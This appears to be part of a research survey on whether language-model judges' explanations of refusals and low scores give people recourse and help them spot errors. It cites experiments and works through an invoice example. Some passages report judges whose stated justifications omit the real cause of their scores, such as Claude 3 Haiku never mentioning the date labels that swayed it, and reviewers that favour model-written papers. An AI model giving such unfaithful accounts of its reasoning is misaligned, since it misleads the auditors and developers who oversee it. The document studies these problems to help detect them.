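*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) measured how often this happens when a request is refused under written rules and a language model explains why. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets over $100,000 and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. Gemma 4 12B correctly explained that the assets were too high. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

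Arunkumar calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. A refusal can have several independent reasons, each a set of facts that is enough to cause it. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every set. Citing only the family's assets is not enough, because the home is a separate reason for refusal. If two reasons depend on the applicant's role, citing the role is enough, because changing it can remove both.

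Because the rules are exact, a program can check this. Arunkumar used seven rule systems. Four control access to documents, code and computing clusters, and three cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of them, no single true reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons. The exception was a code-hosting policy whose reasons share a fact about the user's role. These shares are calculated by weighting every possible combination of facts equally, so they are not rates among real applicants.

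Twenty models then explained a sample of 420 refusals, half of which had several reasons. The larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. Another model extracted the facts each explanation cited. Arunkumar also labeled 200 of the explanations, and those labels led to the same verdict on recourse as the model's extractions in 95% of cases. The table shows the share of explanations that were recourse-valid.

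| Reasons for the refusal | 11 small open models | The same models, told to name every reason | Four open models with reasoning on | Five frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

When a refusal has several reasons, checking whether the stated reasons are true does not show whether the explanation gives the person recourse. In these cases, 37% of the explanations that cited a complete true reason still gave no recourse. For the small open models, a true reason predicted recourse with an AUROC of 0.93 when the refusal had one reason, but 0.49, no better than chance, when it had several.

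Arunkumar also had three judge models rate 2,800 of the explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5, and their ratings barely separated the recourse-valid ones from the rest (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When asked whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUROC of 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8 27B reached only 0.67, so getting useful ratings from this question also requires a strong judge. All three could work out the answer from the written rules, which a judge scoring an invoice does not have.

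Recourse validity is also a lenient measure, because it counts an explanation as valid even if the reader would have to guess the right change. Arunkumar therefore asked three open models what the person should change and applied their advice as written. At least 81% of the explanations proposed a usable change, but making that change reversed the refusal in only 17% to 21% of cases. Asking for advice instead of reasons hardly affected recourse validity, but telling models to name every reason raised it by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had started below 90%.

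### From refusals to low scores

These findings concern refusals under fixed rules, so applying them to a judge's scores is an inference. CONSTRUCT's formulas show why the inference is plausible. In an invented example, an invoice has seven fields, and the date and the total are both wrong.

| Call | Both wrong | Date corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
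| Numeric field | 0.28 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Five-step field | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Fault list | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Evidence | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Final score | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

The fault list call scored lowest, so the user sees its explanation. Suppose that explanation mentions only the date. The user corrects the date, and the score rises from 0.23 to 0.32. The explanation was correct and may have been faithful, but acting on it helped little. Under the fault list and evidence prompts, the judge must score very low if even one field is suspect, much like a rule that a request is refused for any violation. The harmonic average in the two field calls has a similar, weaker effect.

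A second error in an answer can easily go unnoticed. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers that had either adopted or avoided a planted false claim. People reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that seemed to have avoided the claim. In 22 of them, the answer contained a different, real error. One answer avoided a false statement about the US financial regulator but wrongly credited the regulator with the effect of a lease-accounting rule. The review covered only flagged answers, so it does not show how common second errors are.

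CONSTRUCT could reduce the problem by showing the selected explanation together with every field that the judge flagged.

### The repair test

A developer can test whether a justification is a useful guide to repairs by correcting only the named fault and having the judge score the output again. Deleting an objection from the judge's notes leaves the fault in the output, whereas this test removes the fault itself. If the correct output is known, the developer can also calculate how much of the lost score the repair restores:

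share restored = (score after the repair − original score) / (score with every fault corrected − original score)

In the invented example, correcting the date restores 0.09 / 0.71, or about an eighth of the lost score. The share could be low because the date had little effect on the judge's score, or because the total was enough to keep the score low even with the date corrected. To find out which, the developer can correct everything except the date. If the score stays low, the wrong date is enough to keep it low, even though correcting only the date helps little.

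Some outputs chosen for their low scores will have scored low by chance, and these will tend to score higher the second time even if nobody changes them. The developer should therefore also rescore the unrepaired output several times for comparison. Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical scores. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed for a judge of teaching videos, yet the judge's average error rose from 0.55 to 0.60 points on a five-point scale in a repeat run.

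The edit can have side effects too. If one line item on an invoice is corrected, the total may no longer match. In longer texts, a model asked to fix one sentence may also polish others, and judges may give higher scores for the style. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that language-model reviewers favoured research papers written by language models. In 15 pairs of papers where this preference was especially strong, human annotators chose the human-written paper 57% of the time and the model-written one 33%. As a control, the same model could rewrite the passage but keep the fault.

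The prompt should not mention that the output is a revision, since knowing this lowered most judges' scores in the anchoring experiment. A judge that must find fault may also raise a new objection after every fix. In *LLM-REVal*, some human-written papers kept scoring low through repeated rounds of simulated review and revision, although real reviewers had given them about 5 out of 10 and a conference had accepted one of them.

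Even a large rise in the score does not prove the repair was right. A judge might misread 03/04/2024 on an American invoice as April 3 and mark the correct date, March 4, as an error. A user who then changes the date makes the output wrong, and the same judge may well give it a higher score. The repair test measures only what affects the judge's score, so someone still has to compare the new value with the invoice.

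### Does the text help people spot errors?

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, introduced a measure of whether justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, which they call *error verifiability*. They divide answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without the justification. They then measure readers' accuracy with the justification in each group:

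verifiability = (sum of the accuracy in the four groups) / 4

A reader who guesses at random scores 0.5, and a reader who accepts every answer also scores 0.5, even if 90% of the answers are right and accepting them all gives an ordinary accuracy of 90%.

Nineteen students who had passed a mathematics test judged answers to competition problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification. The difference is about four judgments in 150, so it could be chance, but the justifications clearly did not help the students much. Justifications did help language models that had to judge without reasoning first, raising their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. A justification seems to be most useful to a reader who could not have checked the answer alone.

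For larger experiments, Zhu and colleagues used language models as the readers. More accurate generators did not write more verifiable justifications, and often wrote less verifiable ones. Adding new information helped consistently, while simplifying the language or numbering the steps did not. In mathematics, it helped to compare the answer with other attempts at the same problem and point out where they disagreed. For factual questions, it helped to have a stronger model check each claim. CONSTRUCT already has other attempts to compare, because it makes four calls besides the one whose text the user sees, and those calls may disagree with it.

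People can also rely too much on written explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked details that a language model had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as the location of a study. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person could consult either the full article, three relevant paragraphs or an explanation by a language model. The last two columns follow from the published averages for acceptance and accuracy.

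| Support | Seconds per answer | All answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | about 84% | about 19% |
| Written explanation | 25 | 86.5% | about 98% | about 60% |

The explanations saved time but led people to accept far more wrong answers. The effect was larger for lists and summaries than for short facts. The task resembles checking CONSTRUCT's output, but the prompt asked for a justification of each answer, whereas CONSTRUCT's explanations of low scores are objections to the output. With CONSTRUCT, the corresponding mistake would be rejecting a correct output because the objection sounds convincing.

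Showing people evidence seems safer than showing them an AI's reasoning. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports experiments in which people checked factual sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. Search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. After the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full assessment with its confidence made them less accurate overall.

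Showing arguments both for and against an output may also help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people whether a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were right, when half of the answers were wrong. People accepted about 54% of the wrong answers when shown no explanation, 57% when shown arguments in favour, and 47% when shown arguments for and against. With only 25 people per condition, these differences are uncertain. A pipeline could do the same by showing the text from its highest-scoring call next to the objection, as long as that call's prompt had allowed the judge to defend the output.

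Only the *EduPanel* experiment tested unjustified low scores. Twelve experts rated teaching videos on ten criteria, then saw the judge's scores and rationales and said how much they agreed. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the scores to be at least two points too high or too low. The experts disagreed with 51% of the scores that were too high but only 40% of those that were too low. They disagreed with 10% of the judge's accurate scores. If the rationale next to an altered score still matched the original score, the errors were easier to spot than a judge's real mistakes would be.

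The experts seldom changed their own ratings, even after seeing a false score. But they had watched and rated the videos first, and the researchers had warned them that the judge could be wrong. A reviewer who opens a document because of its low score has neither advantage. But not everyone defers to an accusation. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that 373 people disagreed more with an AI's verdicts when the AI expressed more confidence, especially when the verdict was that someone had lied. The participants saw no written reasons for the verdicts.

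An objection can also reveal an error that people missed. The judge in *EduPanel* flagged a biology video for placing DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle, an error that none of the twelve experts had marked down.

### What each use requires

Whether a justification is good enough depends on what the reader wants to do with it.

| Use | What the reader needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
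| Reviewing a document | The location of a real fault | Compare the named fault with the source |
| Deciding whether to reject an output | Help in telling wrong outputs from right ones | Compare readers' decisions with and without the text |
| Correcting an output | Every fault that keeps the score low | Repair the named faults and score again |
| Debugging the judge | What lowered the score | Change one detail at a time and score again |
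| Auditing the judge for bias | Influences the judge may not mention | Add, remove and swap labels |

In document review, a justification is useful if it helps the reviewer find an error, such as a wrong date, even if the judge gave the low score for another reason. The reviewer should still check the other fields before approving the document.

The accuracy of a judge's objections can depend heavily on the kind of fault. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had AI systems review copies of scientific papers without planted errors. A panel judged 30% of the leading models' objections to the mathematics clearly false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers. For objections to general issues, the figure was only 3%. A team that reviews invoices could count false objections separately for dates, totals and missing fields, and tell reviewers which kinds are usually wrong.

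A person affected by a decision, such as a student whose essay gets a low mark, needs to know what produced it and everything that has to change. Legal requirements may not guarantee this. US credit rules require lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, but according to the official guidance, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Arunkumar points out that a notice can follow this guidance and still leave out a reason that would lead to another refusal.

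Developers who want to fix a judge need to know what lowered its scores. Suppose a judge marks down many correct invoices and writes each time that the date format is unclear, but it scores them low because of a label in the prompt that names a cheap model. A developer who trusts the justification will rewrite the instructions about dates, and the scores will stay low. The developer could find the cause by removing the label from a few prompts and scoring the same invoices again.

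An auditor looking for bias is in a worse position. Date labels swayed Claude 3 Haiku's choice of stories, but its justifications never mentioned them, so an auditor who had only the justifications would have wrongly concluded that the model was unbiased.
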